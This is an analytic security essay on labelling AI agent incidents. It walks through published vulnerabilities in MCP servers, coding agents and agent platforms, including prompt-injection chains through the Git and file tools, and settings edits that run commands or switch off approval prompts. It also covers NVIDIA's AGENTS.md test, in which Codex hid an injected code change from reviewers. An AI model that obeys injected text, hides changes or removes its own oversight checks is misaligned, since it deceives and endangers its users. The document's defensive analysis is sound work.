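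It makes more sense for "tool misuse" to cover both attacks and accidents than to require an attacker, because investigators may never establish whether there was one. The booking agent could book 500 seats because of an attack or a misread departure time, and the company would want a limit on the quantity either way. There is still a case for requiring an attacker, since "misuse" usually implies bad intent and accidents can need different defences. A filter for hostile text, for example, would not have saved the user's database. The incident record can keep the distinction by noting whether there was an attacker, with "unknown" entered when nobody can establish this.

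## Tools that run code because of how they are built

A tool with a harmless name and a narrow schema can still contain an interpreter. An example from older software is PHPMailer, an email library that could end up starting an attacker's program. The model never sees the code, so it can't tell such a tool from one that only sends a message or reads a file, and neither can a reviewer who reads only the schema.

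### How an interpreter gets into a tool

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant gets a fifth tool, count_lines, which takes a filename and returns the number of lines in that file. The developer uses wc, a standard Unix program, to count them.

```
# Unsafe: a shell parses the whole line
count_lines(filename):
    return run_in_shell("wc -l " + filename)

# Safer: no shell, one folder, no extra options
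count_lines(filename):
    path = full_path("/shared/invoices", filename)
    if path is outside "/shared/invoices": refuse
    return run_program("wc", ["-l", "--", path])
```

The unsafe version pastes the filename into a line that a shell parses, so a command separator in the name starts a second command. The safer version starts wc directly and passes the path as a separate item. The double hyphen tells wc that no more options follow, and the folder check keeps the tool away from other files. Both versions have the same schema, but an attacker can make the first do anything the process has the privileges to do, while the second can only count lines in one folder. (A version that opened the file and counted the lines in its own code would be better still, because it wouldn't start another program at all.)

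Passing arguments separately doesn't always prevent a shell from interpreting them. FastMCP, a framework for building MCP applications, passed arguments separately in two of its install commands. But on Windows, the programs it started were often small wrapper scripts that run through the command shell cmd.exe, which interpreted special characters in a server's name. OSV's *FastMCP has a Command Injection vulnerability* classifies the flaw as OS command injection (CWE-78) and lists 3.2.0 as the fixed version.

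A tool can also run code without using a shell. A calculator tool may evaluate its argument as code. A tool that restores a saved session may load a serialised object, and some formats, such as Python's pickle, allow the object to run code while it loads. A tool that writes letters may paste the model's text into a template before rendering the template, so the template engine evaluates any expressions in the text. If the tool instead passes the text as a value to a finished template, the engine normally prints the text without evaluating it.

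The harness can have such faults too. Zhang and colleagues give as examples a parser that evaluates an argument the model wrote, which may be code injection (CWE-94), and a loader that unpickles a skill from a marketplace, which may be unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502).

Hidden interpreters are easy to classify in step 3 of the procedure because the operator of count_lines, unlike the operator of a shell tool, never agreed to run anyone's commands. If a stranger's filename starts a program, it counts as unexpected code execution, regardless of which kind of interpreter ran the program.

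### Three cases from the public register

At first, agent programs such as Claude Desktop could connect only to MCP servers on the same machine. Many users got around this with mcp-remote, a program that runs locally and passes messages to a server elsewhere. When mcp-remote connects, the server may require a login and send the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser.

On Windows, the library that opened the browser put the address into a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell. PowerShell evaluated expressions in the address, so a malicious server could send an address that ran commands on the user's machine. JFrog, which discovered the flaw, explains in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) that the library used no shell on macOS and Linux, so an attacker there could start programs but had little control over their arguments. Even if the server was honest,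 somebody on the same local network could hijack an unencrypted connection and send a malicious address.

All this happens while mcp-remote is connecting, before the model has called any tool. Zealynx's *mcp-remote OAuth shell injection (CVE-2025-6514)*, an entry in the security firm's incident library, lists "Tool Misuse" as a primary threat and remote code execution as the impact. The impact is right, but the threat should be labeled unexpected code execution, because no agent misused a tool and the user had agreed only to open a login page.

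Flowise is a drag-and-drop builder for language model applications. Its CustomMCP node, which connects to an outside MCP server, takes the connection settings as text. According to MITRE's *Flowise has Remote Code Execution vulnerability* (2025), a function named convertToValidJSONString passed this text to JavaScript's Function constructor, which ran it as code with the full privileges of the server process. The function's name suggests that the developers wanted to accept settings that weren't quite valid JSON, a plain data format. An ordinary JSON parser would have returned data or an error message without running any code.

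Published accounts disagree on whether an attacker needs credentials to exploit the flaw. The maintainers' advisory, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), states that an attacker needs an API token, but its severity score of 10.0 assumes an attacker with no privileges. Counting the token as a low privilege would only reduce the score to 9.9. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* also says that attackers need no authentication, and reports that they have exploited the flaw. With or without a token, an attacker could exploit the flaw without going through the model. Corgea's *Flowise vulnerable to RCE via Dynamic function constructor injection* describes a related flaw in which an ordinary web request carries the settings to the same kind of constructor.

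The third program, gemini-mcp-tool, lets an agent send prompts to Gemini CLI. Putting an @ sign before a file's name in a prompt adds that file's contents. OSV's *gemini-mcp-tool vulnerable to OS command injection and @file exfiltration via prompt quoting* (2026) describes two effects under one CVE number. On any system, untrusted prompt text could name files outside the project, such as a user's private login keys, and Gemini CLI would read them. On Windows, the text could also reach cmd.exe and run commands. The command injection is unexpected code execution, but the file reading is tool misuse because Gemini CLI's file parser only looks up a file by name and copies its contents.

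The first public advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) gemini-mcp-tool execAsync Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), doesn't show this difference. It covers only code execution and doesn't limit it to Windows. The organisation reported the flaw in July 2025 and published it in January 2026 without a fix, so its only advice was to restrict interaction with the product. The fix came in June. The maintainer wrote in the release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github jamubc/gemini-mcp-tool v1.1.6*, that the earlier quoting around the prompt "provided no protection". The new version repairs each effect separately, by confining file references to the project folder and by properly quoting arguments to cmd.exe.

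| | mcp-remote | Flowise | gemini-mcp-tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-6514 | CVE-2025-59528 | CVE-2026-0755 |
| Component | Code that opens the login page | CustomMCP node | Code that passes prompts to Gemini CLI |
| Data path | Server's login address to PowerShell | Settings text to the Function constructor | Prompt to the file parser, and on Windows to cmd.exe |
| Weakness | CWE-78 | CWE-94 | CWE-78 |
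| CVSS version 3 score | 9.6 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Fixed version | 0.1.16 | 3.0.6 | 1.1.6 |
| Label | Unexpected code execution | Unexpected code execution | Tool misuse for file reading, unexpected code execution for commands |

MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) is the source for the mcp-remote weakness and score.

### A fixed program with open options

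A tool open to argument injection falls between one that runs no code and one that passes its input to a shell. Injected arguments can make the fixed program do anything its options allow, so a reviewer has to read the program's manual as well as the tool's code. The manual for wc is short, but the manual for tar, a program that packs files into archives, is much longer and describes options that start other programs.

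For example, Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported three flaws in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's reference MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told The Hacker News (2026) that this is the server "developers are expected to copy", so other servers may well have the same flaws.

The server's git_diff tool shows what has changed in a repository, a folder whose history Git tracks. It takes the name of a version to compare with and used to pass that name to Git unchecked. Git treats a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options writes the comparison to a file. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that the comparison is usually empty, so an attacker could use this option to wipe any file the server had permission to change.

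This flaw is labeled tool misuse because Git wrote to a file and ran no attacker code. PHPMailer had the same weakness, CWE-88, but the mail program it called had an option that led to code execution. If someone found such an option for git_diff, the flaw would be relabeled unexpected code execution without any change to the tool's code.

According to MITRE's record for CVE-2025-68144 (2025), the fixed server rejects values that begin with a hyphen, then uses Git to check that the value names a real version. The second check is probably stronger because it accepts only what the tool needs and doesn't rely on a list of dangerous inputs.

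### The Git server combined with a file tool

The other two flaws concern folders. The git_init tool, which creates a repository, accepted any folder that the server process could reach. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), this made the folder available to the server's other tools. An attacker could turn a folder of login keys into a repository and have Git read the keys into the model's context. Cyata adds that sending the keys to the attacker would require a second tool.

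An operator could also start the server with a setting that limited it to one repository. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) explains that the server didn't check later tool calls against this limit, so an agent could work on any other repository the server could access.

| Flaw | Weakness | CVSS version 3 / version 4 | Repair | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, git_init accepts any folder | CWE-22 | 8.8 / 6.5 | Tool removed in 2025.9.25 | Tool misuse |
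| CVE-2025-68144, added options | CWE-88 | 8.1 / 6.3 | Argument checks in 2025.12.18 | Tool misuse |
| CVE-2025-68145, ignored repository limit | CWE-22 | 7.1 / 6.4 | Path check in 2025.12.18 | Tool misuse, or more exactly privilege compromise |
| git_init with a file tool | | | Removal of git_init, and limits on the file tool | Unexpected code execution |

Privilege compromise, OWASP's T3, suits the ignored limit better because the operator had set a boundary and the agent went past it. With git_init there was no boundary to cross. (The version 4 score of 6.4 comes from OSV's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025). The Hacker News gives the version 4 scores of the last two flaws the other way round.)

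None of the three flaws runs an attacker's code by itself, so Cyata also needed a tool that writes files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server or the one built into many code editors. When someone adds files to a repository, Git can pass them through a filter, which is a command named in the repository's configuration. In Cyata's chain, an injected prompt makes the agent create a repository in a folder where it may write. The agent then uses the file tool to write a configuration that names the attacker's command, and calls git_add. Git runs the command in a shell.

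Tracing the attacker's text back from the harm leads to that shell, which ran the text as a program. The operator had agreed to version control and file editing but not to running commands from outsiders, so the chain is unexpected code execution. A reviewer who labelled each tool call separately could miss this, because they would see only a new repository, some saved text and a routine Git operation.

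The Hacker News describes a chain of all three flaws, but the steps it lists don't include the argument injection. They need git_init and, if the operator had set a repository limit, the missing check on that limit, so removing git_init breaks the chain as published. Removing it presumably wouldn't protect an existing repository whose configuration the file tool can write to. Cyata advises operators to check which MCP servers they run together. In TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, Cyata calls Git and Filesystem a "toxic combination" of servers that might each look safe.

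The combination may also have affected how Anthropic treated the report. Cyata's first submission, in June 2025, covered only the folder flaws, and its status became "informative" a day later. In July, Cyata submitted the argument injection and the code execution chain, and Anthropic reopened the report that month.

### When the attacker doesn't need the model

A malicious server could exploit mcp-remote, and a web request could exploit Flowise, without a model processing any input. Paperclip, an open-source platform for running companies staffed by AI agents, could also be exploited this way. It is debatable whether such flaws are agent vulnerabilities.

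Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reports three flaws that Oasis Security described on August 4. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) had covered the most severe one in April. An attacker could open an account without confirming an email address, then approve their own request for a key with board-level rights. Paperclip let only administrators create a company directly, but anyone with board-level rights could import one from a file. That file could define an agent that used the process adapter, which starts a chosen command on the server. Waking the agent started the command. The attack took six requests to the server.

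Oasis Security considers the process adapter "not itself a vulnerability", since administrators are supposed to be able to configure commands. The fault was that people who weren't administrators could reach it. OpenCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) lists improper authentication, missing authorization and an insecure default, but no injection weakness, and gives a score of 10.0. The fix in version 2026.416.0 lets only administrators import new companies.

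Another flaw, scored 9.6, let an attacker reach the same adapter through a developer's browser. Paperclip's local mode treated every request from the developer's machine as an administrator's. Using DNS rebinding, an attacker could point a web page's domain name at that machine, so the browser let the page send requests to Paperclip. Version 0.3.1 checks the hostname in each request. The remaining flaw, scored 8.3, exposed agent documentation and status data because several routes had no access check.

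Under the procedure, the import flaw and the browser flaw are unexpected code execution, because the server ran a stranger's command when the operator had agreed to run only an administrator's. The data exposure is neither unexpected code execution nor tool misuse. A missing authorization check let the attacker request the data from the server, and although the product manages agents, no agent used a tool.

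All these cases can reasonably be treated as ordinary software security problems. They have the same CWE numbers as they would in an online shop. The advisories describe fixes that check paths, arguments, hostnames and user rights, and no fix required retraining a model. Zhang and colleagues call such faults in agents "ordinary software faults", but add that each one is more dangerous because the harness has access to the shell, the files and the user's credentials.

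This argument works less well for the Git server. The server runs on the user's own machine, and in older software the user would have supplied the arguments to git_diff. Adding an extra option would not have been an attack, because users can already overwrite their own files. It can be an attack now because a model writes the arguments, and anyone who can get the model to read a README file, a bug report or a web page can influence what it writes. Baruch Weizman, Cyata's chief technology officer, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that traditional assumptions about trust boundaries "collapse once LLMs are placed in the decision loop". That is a little strong, since programmers have treated text from web forms as hostile for decades and could have applied the same rule here. But the CVE record for git_diff supports his point, because it scores the flaw as one that an attacker can reach over a network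 with no privileges, even though the server is a local program.

Cyata's work shows that outsiders can reach these tools but not how reliably, because it gives no figures for how often a model would make the necessary calls.

Both sides can be right because they describe different parts of an incident record. The weakness and its repair are usually ordinary, but the model can add a new entry point. One way to check whether it did is to imagine replacing the model with a fixed script that never reads outside text. With that script in place, an attacker could still exploit mcp-remote, Flowise and Paperclip, so these are vulnerabilities in agent software that don't depend on an agent's behaviour, and a prompt injection filter would not have protected them. A stranger could no longer reach the Git server's flaws. The result for gemini-mcp-tool is unclear because Zero Day Initiative describes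 remote attackers who need no authentication, while the maintainer mentions only untrusted prompt input.

A separate Paperclip flaw, CVE-2026-41208, falls somewhere in between. GitLab says that an attacker who controls an agent's credential can insert shell commands that the server runs while preparing a workspace. The attacker could steal the credential without involving a model, but a compromised agent already has it.

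### Tools written to do harm

In all the cases so far, an honest developer made a mistake, but a tool's developer can also be the attacker. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies tools whose code is malicious from the start. The attacker uploads such a tool to a public platform, a user installs it, and the agent eventually selects it for an ordinary task. The tool then runs with the agent's access to files and credentials. It doesn't automatically receive the user's prompt, but the agent may pass it as an argument.

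Hu and colleagues listed 13 kinds of malicious behaviour, including stealing credentials, deleting the agent's memory and hijacking its processor. They had coding models write tools that carried out these behaviours. A program checked that each tool worked and differed enough from earlier ones, and sent failures back for another attempt. This produced 1,300 purely malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. The researchers also hid malicious functions in 5,727 real tools from public platforms. A successful tool cost about one to three US cents in model fees, depending on the model. Existing scanners, including the malware service VirusTotal and several made for agent tools, missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms.

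These results show that malicious tools are easy to make and hard to detect. They don't show how many users would install one, because Hu and colleagues studied the tools' code and relied on earlier research for how attackers persuade users to install them.

To exploit a hidden interpreter like the one in count_lines, a stranger must get a suitable filename to the tool, but once a malicious tool is installed, an honest request from the user is enough to set it off. A developer can patch count_lines, while the only sensible response to a malicious tool is to remove it and replace any credentials it could have read.

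Neither label fits such a tool well. Under the procedure, this isn't unexpected code execution, because the user agreed to run the developer's code on that machine, as in the case where a user asked an agent to run a library's tests. The default label is then tool misuse, which is odd for a tool that did exactly what its author intended. Supply chain attack, ASI04 in OWASP's list, is a better description. One of the 13 behaviours is an exception because it involves downloading another program from the attacker's server. If that program runs, unexpected code execution is the right label, since the user agreed only to the code they installed.

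## Files that cause code to run later

In delayed execution, code runs when another program reads a file that the agent wrote or changed earlier. A malicious tool runs its author's code as soon as the agent calls it, but a legitimate file tool can cause code to run later without running anything itself. The bookkeeping assistant's write_file tool, for example, only saved a line of text, which the nightly job then ran. The delay can be shorter than a second or as long as a night.

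### The write, the trigger and the run

Delayed execution takes three steps, and a different program often carries out each one. First, a tool writes a file to disk. Next, an event triggers another program to read the file. The event could be the clock reaching 2 a.m., a developer opening a folder, or an editor detecting that a file has changed. Finally, that program, or an interpreter it starts, runs a command from the file.

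Many programs on a developer's machine read files that tell them what code to run. Editors read settings that can name helper programs to start. Build systems read the steps for compiling and testing a project, and schedulers start scripts at set times. The agent's own harness also reads configuration files, which may contain the commands that start its MCP servers.

An incident should be labeled unexpected code execution only once the attacker's code runs. It is too early to use that label when the agent writes the file, because the same bytes are harmless in a folder that no program reads. The trigger is usually an innocent action, as when the developer opened a folder, and can't be used to tell what the file contains. Until the code runs, the label is tool misuse, as it was for the nightly job, and the incident report should name the program that will read the file so that someone can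 remove the attacker's line before it runs.

The same steps can occur without an attacker. Suppose an employee asks the bookkeeping assistant to tidy up one of the nightly scripts, and the assistant introduces a mistake that deletes the archive. If the company had agreed to run only scripts written by its staff, this is arguably unexpected code execution. If it lets employees edit scripts through the assistant, it is tool misuse, as when the assistant deleted the invoices through its shell.

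### Settings that start programs or change permissions

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an agent mode that can edit files in VS Code. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that Copilot saved each edit to disk before the user could click "keep" or "undo", so "keep" did nothing.

A GitHub researcher found that Copilot could change a settings file and cause code to run before the user could undo the change. The researcher put instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Copilot about the issue. Copilot changed the editor's settings for starting an MCP server, VS Code reloaded the settings, and a calculator opened, standing in for an attacker's program. Clicking "undo" would have restored the settings file, but the program had already started.

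GitHub credits two outside researchers, Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier, with reporting the same underlying problem. In Rehberger's version, the agent changed a setting so that the harness stopped asking the user to approve tool calls. The public register lists this as CVE-2025-53773, and MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) links to his article.

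Rehberger's setting removes a check rather than starting a program. An injected instruction can then use the agent's shell tool without anyone's consent. Changing the setting is closest to privilege compromise (OWASP's T3), because the agent has given itself more freedom than the user allowed. If the shell then runs the attacker's command, the whole attack counts as unexpected code execution.

The CVE record lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected and 17.14.12 as the fixed version. GitHub's account is about VS Code, a separate Microsoft editor, so a VS Code user who searches the register by product could miss this flaw.

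The code editor Cursor had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-54135. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor's agent could write files inside the open project without approval. The agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot, often used for settings), but not to create one. If a project had no MCP settings file yet, an injected instruction could lead the agent to create one that ran an attacker's command. SecurityWeek reports that Aim Labs discovered the flaw. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.9.

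The Copilot record uses CWE-77 (command injection). The Cursor record uses CWE-78 (OS command injection) and CWE-829, which covers products that include functionality from an untrusted source. CWE-829 fits best. The two injection entries fit poorly here, as they do for run_shell, because the settings file is supposed to name a command and the attacker only changes which one.

GitHub writes that VS Code no longer lets the agent edit files outside the open workspace. It also said that VS Code would later ask for confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files inside the workspace. VS Code's current documentation describes this confirmation but warns that commands and other tools may still change those files, and that automatic approval modes can bypass the confirmation.

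A protection like this also needs a correct list of sensitive files and the ways to change them. Cursor's rule covered the right kind of file, but only if the file already existed. A check just before the code runs avoids some of this difficulty. For example, GitHub mentions a dialog that the user has to accept before VS Code starts an MCP server, which can work whichever tool wrote the settings.

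### Project configuration that runs on opening

An attacker can sometimes write the file directly, without using the agent. Claude Code reads settings from the project folder so that everyone working on a project gets the same configuration. Anyone who can add files to the project can therefore change those settings, and a developer who downloads the project also downloads the changes.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report three ways they found to exploit this. One used hooks, commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points in its work, for example to format code after every edit. They created a project with a hook that opened a calculator at startup. Claude Code asked in a dialog whether to trust the folder and said it might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, and the calculator opened without another prompt.

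This is unexpected code execution, even though the user clicked "Yes, proceed". The dialog suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything, as it normally does for shell commands, so the user didn't agree to run the hook by clicking. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 by making the warning clearer. If a user reads the new warning and still accepts, the same hook could count as code the user agreed to run. In that case, the incident would mainly be a supply chain attack.

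Donenfeld and Vanunu also showed that a project could make Claude Code run the startup commands for its MCP servers before the user had time to read the trust dialog. This finding doesn't raise the same question, because the user hadn't agreed to anything. Their timeline links CVE-2025-59536 to this finding, not to the hooks. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) classifies the flaw as code injection (CWE-94) and lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version. Anthropic's fix makes the commands wait for the user's approval, whatever the project's settings are.

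Another program can also run the code in such a file. Yarn is a package manager that installs a JavaScript project's libraries. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how Claude Code could run code from a project's Yarn configuration when it checked Yarn's version number, again before the user had accepted the trust dialog. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) limits the flaw to Yarn 3.0 and above and lists 1.0.39 as the fixed version of Claude Code. Printing a version number is normally harmless, so a harness that checks only a command's name can overlook the files that the command reads.

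The third Check Point finding, CVE-2026-21852, involves the same settings file and trigger as the hooks, but no attacker code. A project could change the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Those requests include the user's API key, which identifies the account to bill. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) explains that Claude Code sent requests to the new address before it showed the trust dialog, so an attacker could get the key as soon as the user opened the project. Since version 2.0.65, Claude Code has waited for the user's consent before sending requests.

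"Credential leak" is the most accurate description of this attack. It isn't unexpected code execution, because no interpreter ran the address as a program, and it isn't really tool misuse, because the harness sent the key before the model had called any tool. Someone who has to choose between the two categories can use tool misuse as the default. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an attacker with the leaked key could read, add and delete a whole team's shared files, while the hooks and the MCP commands compromised one developer's machine.

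| Flaw | File | Weakness | CVSS score (version) | Fixed version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Editor settings | CWE-77 | 7.8 (3.1) | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 | Unexpected code execution |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | MCP settings | CWE-78, CWE-829 | 8.6 (3.1) | 1.3.9 | Unexpected code execution |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | MCP settings in the project | CWE-94 | 8.7 (4.0) | 1.0.111 | Unexpected code execution |
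| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Project settings | CWE-522, poorly protected credentials | 5.3 (4.0) | 2.0.65 | Neither fits well |

All the Claude Code flaws would still exist if a fixed script replaced the model, because the harness or Yarn read the files before the model was involved. A prompt injection filter would not have stopped any of them, but it might have stopped the attacks on Copilot and Cursor, where the attacker had to get the model to write the file.

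### Instruction files

Coding agents also read files such as AGENTS.md, which contain instructions in ordinary language about a project's structure and conventions. The harness adds these instructions to the prompt, and the model generally follows them, but no program runs AGENTS.md as code.

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from NVIDIA's red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them, describes what happens when an attacker writes this file. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a small Go program that used a malicious library. Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and the library ran there during the build. When the library detected that it was in a Codex environment, it wrote an AGENTS.md file that told the agent to add a five-minute pause to the program and not to mention it.

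Codex added the pause and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a project. In a code comment, it also asked AI summarisers not to mention the pause, and the summary of the pull request did not mention it.

The attacker wrote both the library's code and the text in AGENTS.md. The library's code ran, but the developer had chosen to use that library, so this part is a supply chain attack. The text in AGENTS.md only went to a model, which isn't an interpreter. Its effect was a changed source file, and source code is data until somebody compiles or runs it. NVIDIA suggests that an attacker might get code to run in the automatic checks that many projects perform on pull requests, but it did not demonstrate this. The change to the source file, which it did demonstrate, is tool misuse.

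An instruction file also has less direct power than a settings file. If a settings file names a command, the editor or harness may run that command without involving the model. An instruction file can act only through the model's later tool calls, each of which the permission gate can check. An attacker can therefore use it to do only what the agent's tools allow. If the agent can only read and write files, the worst immediate result is a bad file. If it has a shell, the instruction file could lead to almost anything, but only after the agent calls the shell. The incident becomes unexpected code execution when the agent makes that call or a build runs the changed source.

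NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of a compromised dependency, meaning a malicious library that a project relies on, and whether a reviewer would see the change. NVIDIA answered that attackers could use AI to adapt their changes and that manual review has limits. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack doesn't add significant risk beyond the compromised dependency itself, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

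OpenAI is right about the program that NVIDIA tested. AGENTS.md gave the attacker a less direct way to do something they could already do. The program used the malicious library, so the attacker's code would run wherever the program ran, and the library could have paused the program for five minutes without Codex.

The added risk is larger if the library and the finished program run in different places. Developers often use a library only for testing, so it never reaches their customers. If that library gets an agent to change the program's source, the change can reach customers and will remain after somebody deletes the library. A malicious library could also edit the source directly, but the developer might be more suspicious of a change unrelated to the agent's work. NVIDIA didn't compare the two methods, so it's hard to know how much the agent's involvement helps the attacker.

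OpenAI's argument about compromised dependencies also assumes that the attacker is already running code, so it doesn't cover Novee's later attack on Codex, which needed only a GitHub issue. Underhill reports that OpenAI did make changes in response to that attack.

### Generated infrastructure scripts

Terraform is a program that creates servers, networks and storage in the cloud from text files that describe them. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T11, an agent writes Terraform scripts that contain hidden commands. The commands don't run until an engineer or an automated process tells Terraform to apply the scripts.

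A Terraform script can include commands for Terraform to run, or create a server that runs a startup script. It therefore makes sense to treat Terraform as an interpreter, like a database engine that can start other programs, even though most of a script describes what should exist and looks more like a database query than a program. As with such a database, a hidden change to the script would then count as unexpected code execution once Terraform applied it, even if the change only made private storage public.

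OWASP's choice of T11 is therefore correct if someone runs the script. The engineer agreed to run infrastructure scripts the agent had written for the team, but not commands an outsider had hidden in them. Approving the script without noticing the commands doesn't change this. If the engineer notices them and deletes the script, the agent has produced a harmful file that never ran, so the label is tool misuse.

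### Tool updates that keep old permissions

A tool's own code is also a file that someone can change after the user has approved the tool. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, tested how agents handle such changes in seven frameworks: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In each, they installed a harmless tool that cleaned up text formatting, then replaced its code with malicious code while keeping the tool's name, description and schema the same.

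The new code inherited the old permissions in all seven frameworks. Some asked the user to confirm individual calls, but this confirmed only that the agent could use the tool and did not check whether the tool's code had changed.

The malicious version still cleaned up the text, but it also sent a file of fake credentials to a test server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a research note. In the main test, the attack succeeded in nearly all of 2,100 tasks, and the user received the correct text in 99.6% of them. The paper's abstract gives lower figures of 97.6% and 95.9%, probably because they include tests with other models and other tools.

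These rates are high because the malicious code was part of the tool's normal operation. The attack succeeded whenever the model called the tool correctly, and the model had no opportunity to refuse. For comparison, the researchers tested an update that instead added an instruction to the tool's description, telling the model to make another call. This worked in only 20.2% of tasks, and success depended heavily on the framework. With the same model, Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none.

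Reviewing the code again at each update would help somewhat. When Kan and colleagues ran a scanner on every new version, it rejected 98.3% of the readable malicious updates, but when they disguised the code, the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks despite the scanner. Accepting only updates similar to the old file didn't work well either, because a threshold strict enough to stop all three attacks also stopped 22 of 40 legitimate updates. Running the tools in a monitored sandbox caught all 30 malicious runs in one test with no false alarms. However, a version that ran its malicious code only outside the sandbox passed, and in a separate test with longer documents, each check took almost two minutes.

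Kan and colleagues conclude that a user's approval should apply to the exact code somebody examined, not to the tool's name. They wrote the tools themselves and tested them under controlled conditions, so the results don't show how often attackers do this to real tools.

The label depends on what the user agreed to run. If the user trusts a developer and accepts all their updates, a malicious update gets the same label as any other malicious tool. If the user approved only one version, running another is unexpected code execution, because the user never agreed to run that code. If a thief takes over an honest developer's account and releases the update, there is also a good case for calling it unexpected code execution, because the user agreed to run only the developer's code.

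### A rule for chains

Most of these attacks combine several weaknesses, so a single label can't describe both the individual weaknesses and the result. A workable rule is to label each weakness by what it does alone and the incident by its furthest demonstrated consequence.

"Alone" means that the attacker can get text to the affected product, and that the product runs in a normal configuration without a second flaw or another vendor's tool. The definition allows for attacker input because no weakness does anything without it. On this reading, Cursor's flaw is unexpected code execution, because Cursor itself started the command from the file its agent had created. The git_init flaw in Anthropic's Git server is tool misuse, because it needed a separate file tool before Git would run an attacker's command.

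"Furthest" refers to how much the attacker could control, not which event came last. If an attacker's program runs and then sends an email, the incident is still unexpected code execution.

"Demonstrated" excludes consequences that someone has only suggested, such as NVIDIA's idea about automatic checks. A test on the researcher's own machine is enough to demonstrate a researcher's attack. For an incident at a company, only what happened at that company counts, so if a stranger's line is added to a script there and an administrator deletes it before it runs, the incident is not code execution.

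| Chain | Weakness and its label | Furthest demonstrated consequence | Label for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| write_file and the nightly job | write_file can change scripts: tool misuse | The job runs the stranger's line | Unexpected code execution |
| Git server and a file tool | git_init accepts any folder: tool misuse | Git runs the attacker's command | Unexpected code execution |
| Cursor's MCP settings | The agent can create settings that Cursor runs: unexpected code execution | Cursor runs the attacker's command | Unexpected code execution |
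| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test | Codex follows instructions that a library wrote: tool misuse | A pull request contains altered source code | Tool misuse |

The "tool misuse" label is for the developer who maintains write_file, who needs to know that the tool can change scripts. The "unexpected code execution" label would help them little, since write_file has no interpreter to remove. That label is for the people who clean up the server, who need to know that a stranger's code ran on it.

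The weakness of this rule is that an investigator who stops at the write will find only tool misuse. The agent's logs often stop there too, because the editor or scheduler that runs the file keeps its own records or none. If nobody has checked those records, the entry for the run should be "unknown", and the label should stay provisional until somebody does.

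## What the label changes: controls, severity and counts

A wrong label can lead a company to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a company files the mail agent's leak as unexpected code execution. The ticket goes to the server team, which moves the agent into a container, checks that only email can leave it, and closes the ticket. The next stranger who asks for the price list still gets it. Now suppose the company files the shell agent's leak as tool misuse. The ticket goes to the email team, which gives the mail program a list of approved recipients. The next time someone injects an instruction, the agent uploads the price list to a website instead, or deletes it.

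### What each control can stop

Suppose an attacker can cause any effect in the set R(t) through a tool t. If a sandbox permits only the effects in a set S, the attacker can still cause those in both sets, R(t) ∩ S.

S has to include sending email, or send_email wouldn't work. Emailing the stolen price list is therefore also in S, so the leak can happen without a flaw in the sandbox. To block this email, the sandbox would have to distinguish it from a legitimate reply, which is the job of a recipient check or a content check.

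A recipient list has the opposite limitation. It reduces R(send_email) to messages sent to approved addresses but leaves R(run_shell) unchanged, because the list doesn't apply when a shell opens a connection or deletes a folder. If the company's mail server enforces the list and a firewall blocks every other outgoing connection, the shell can't mail the file to an unapproved address either, though it can still delete the file.

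| Control | Mail agent | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Permits the leak if it permits email | Limits what any command can reach |
| Removing the interpreter | No effect, since the leak doesn't need one | Removes the attacker's free choice of program |
| Lower process privileges | Little effect if the agent still needs the file and the mail account | Limits which files and programs a command can use |
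| Narrower tool permissions | Can remove access to the price list, or the right to send mail | Helps if the shell goes, or accepts only a few fixed commands |
| Argument checks | Can limit recipients and attachments | Unreliable while a shell parses the whole line |
| Confirmation | Works if the user sees the address and the file | Works if the user understands the command |

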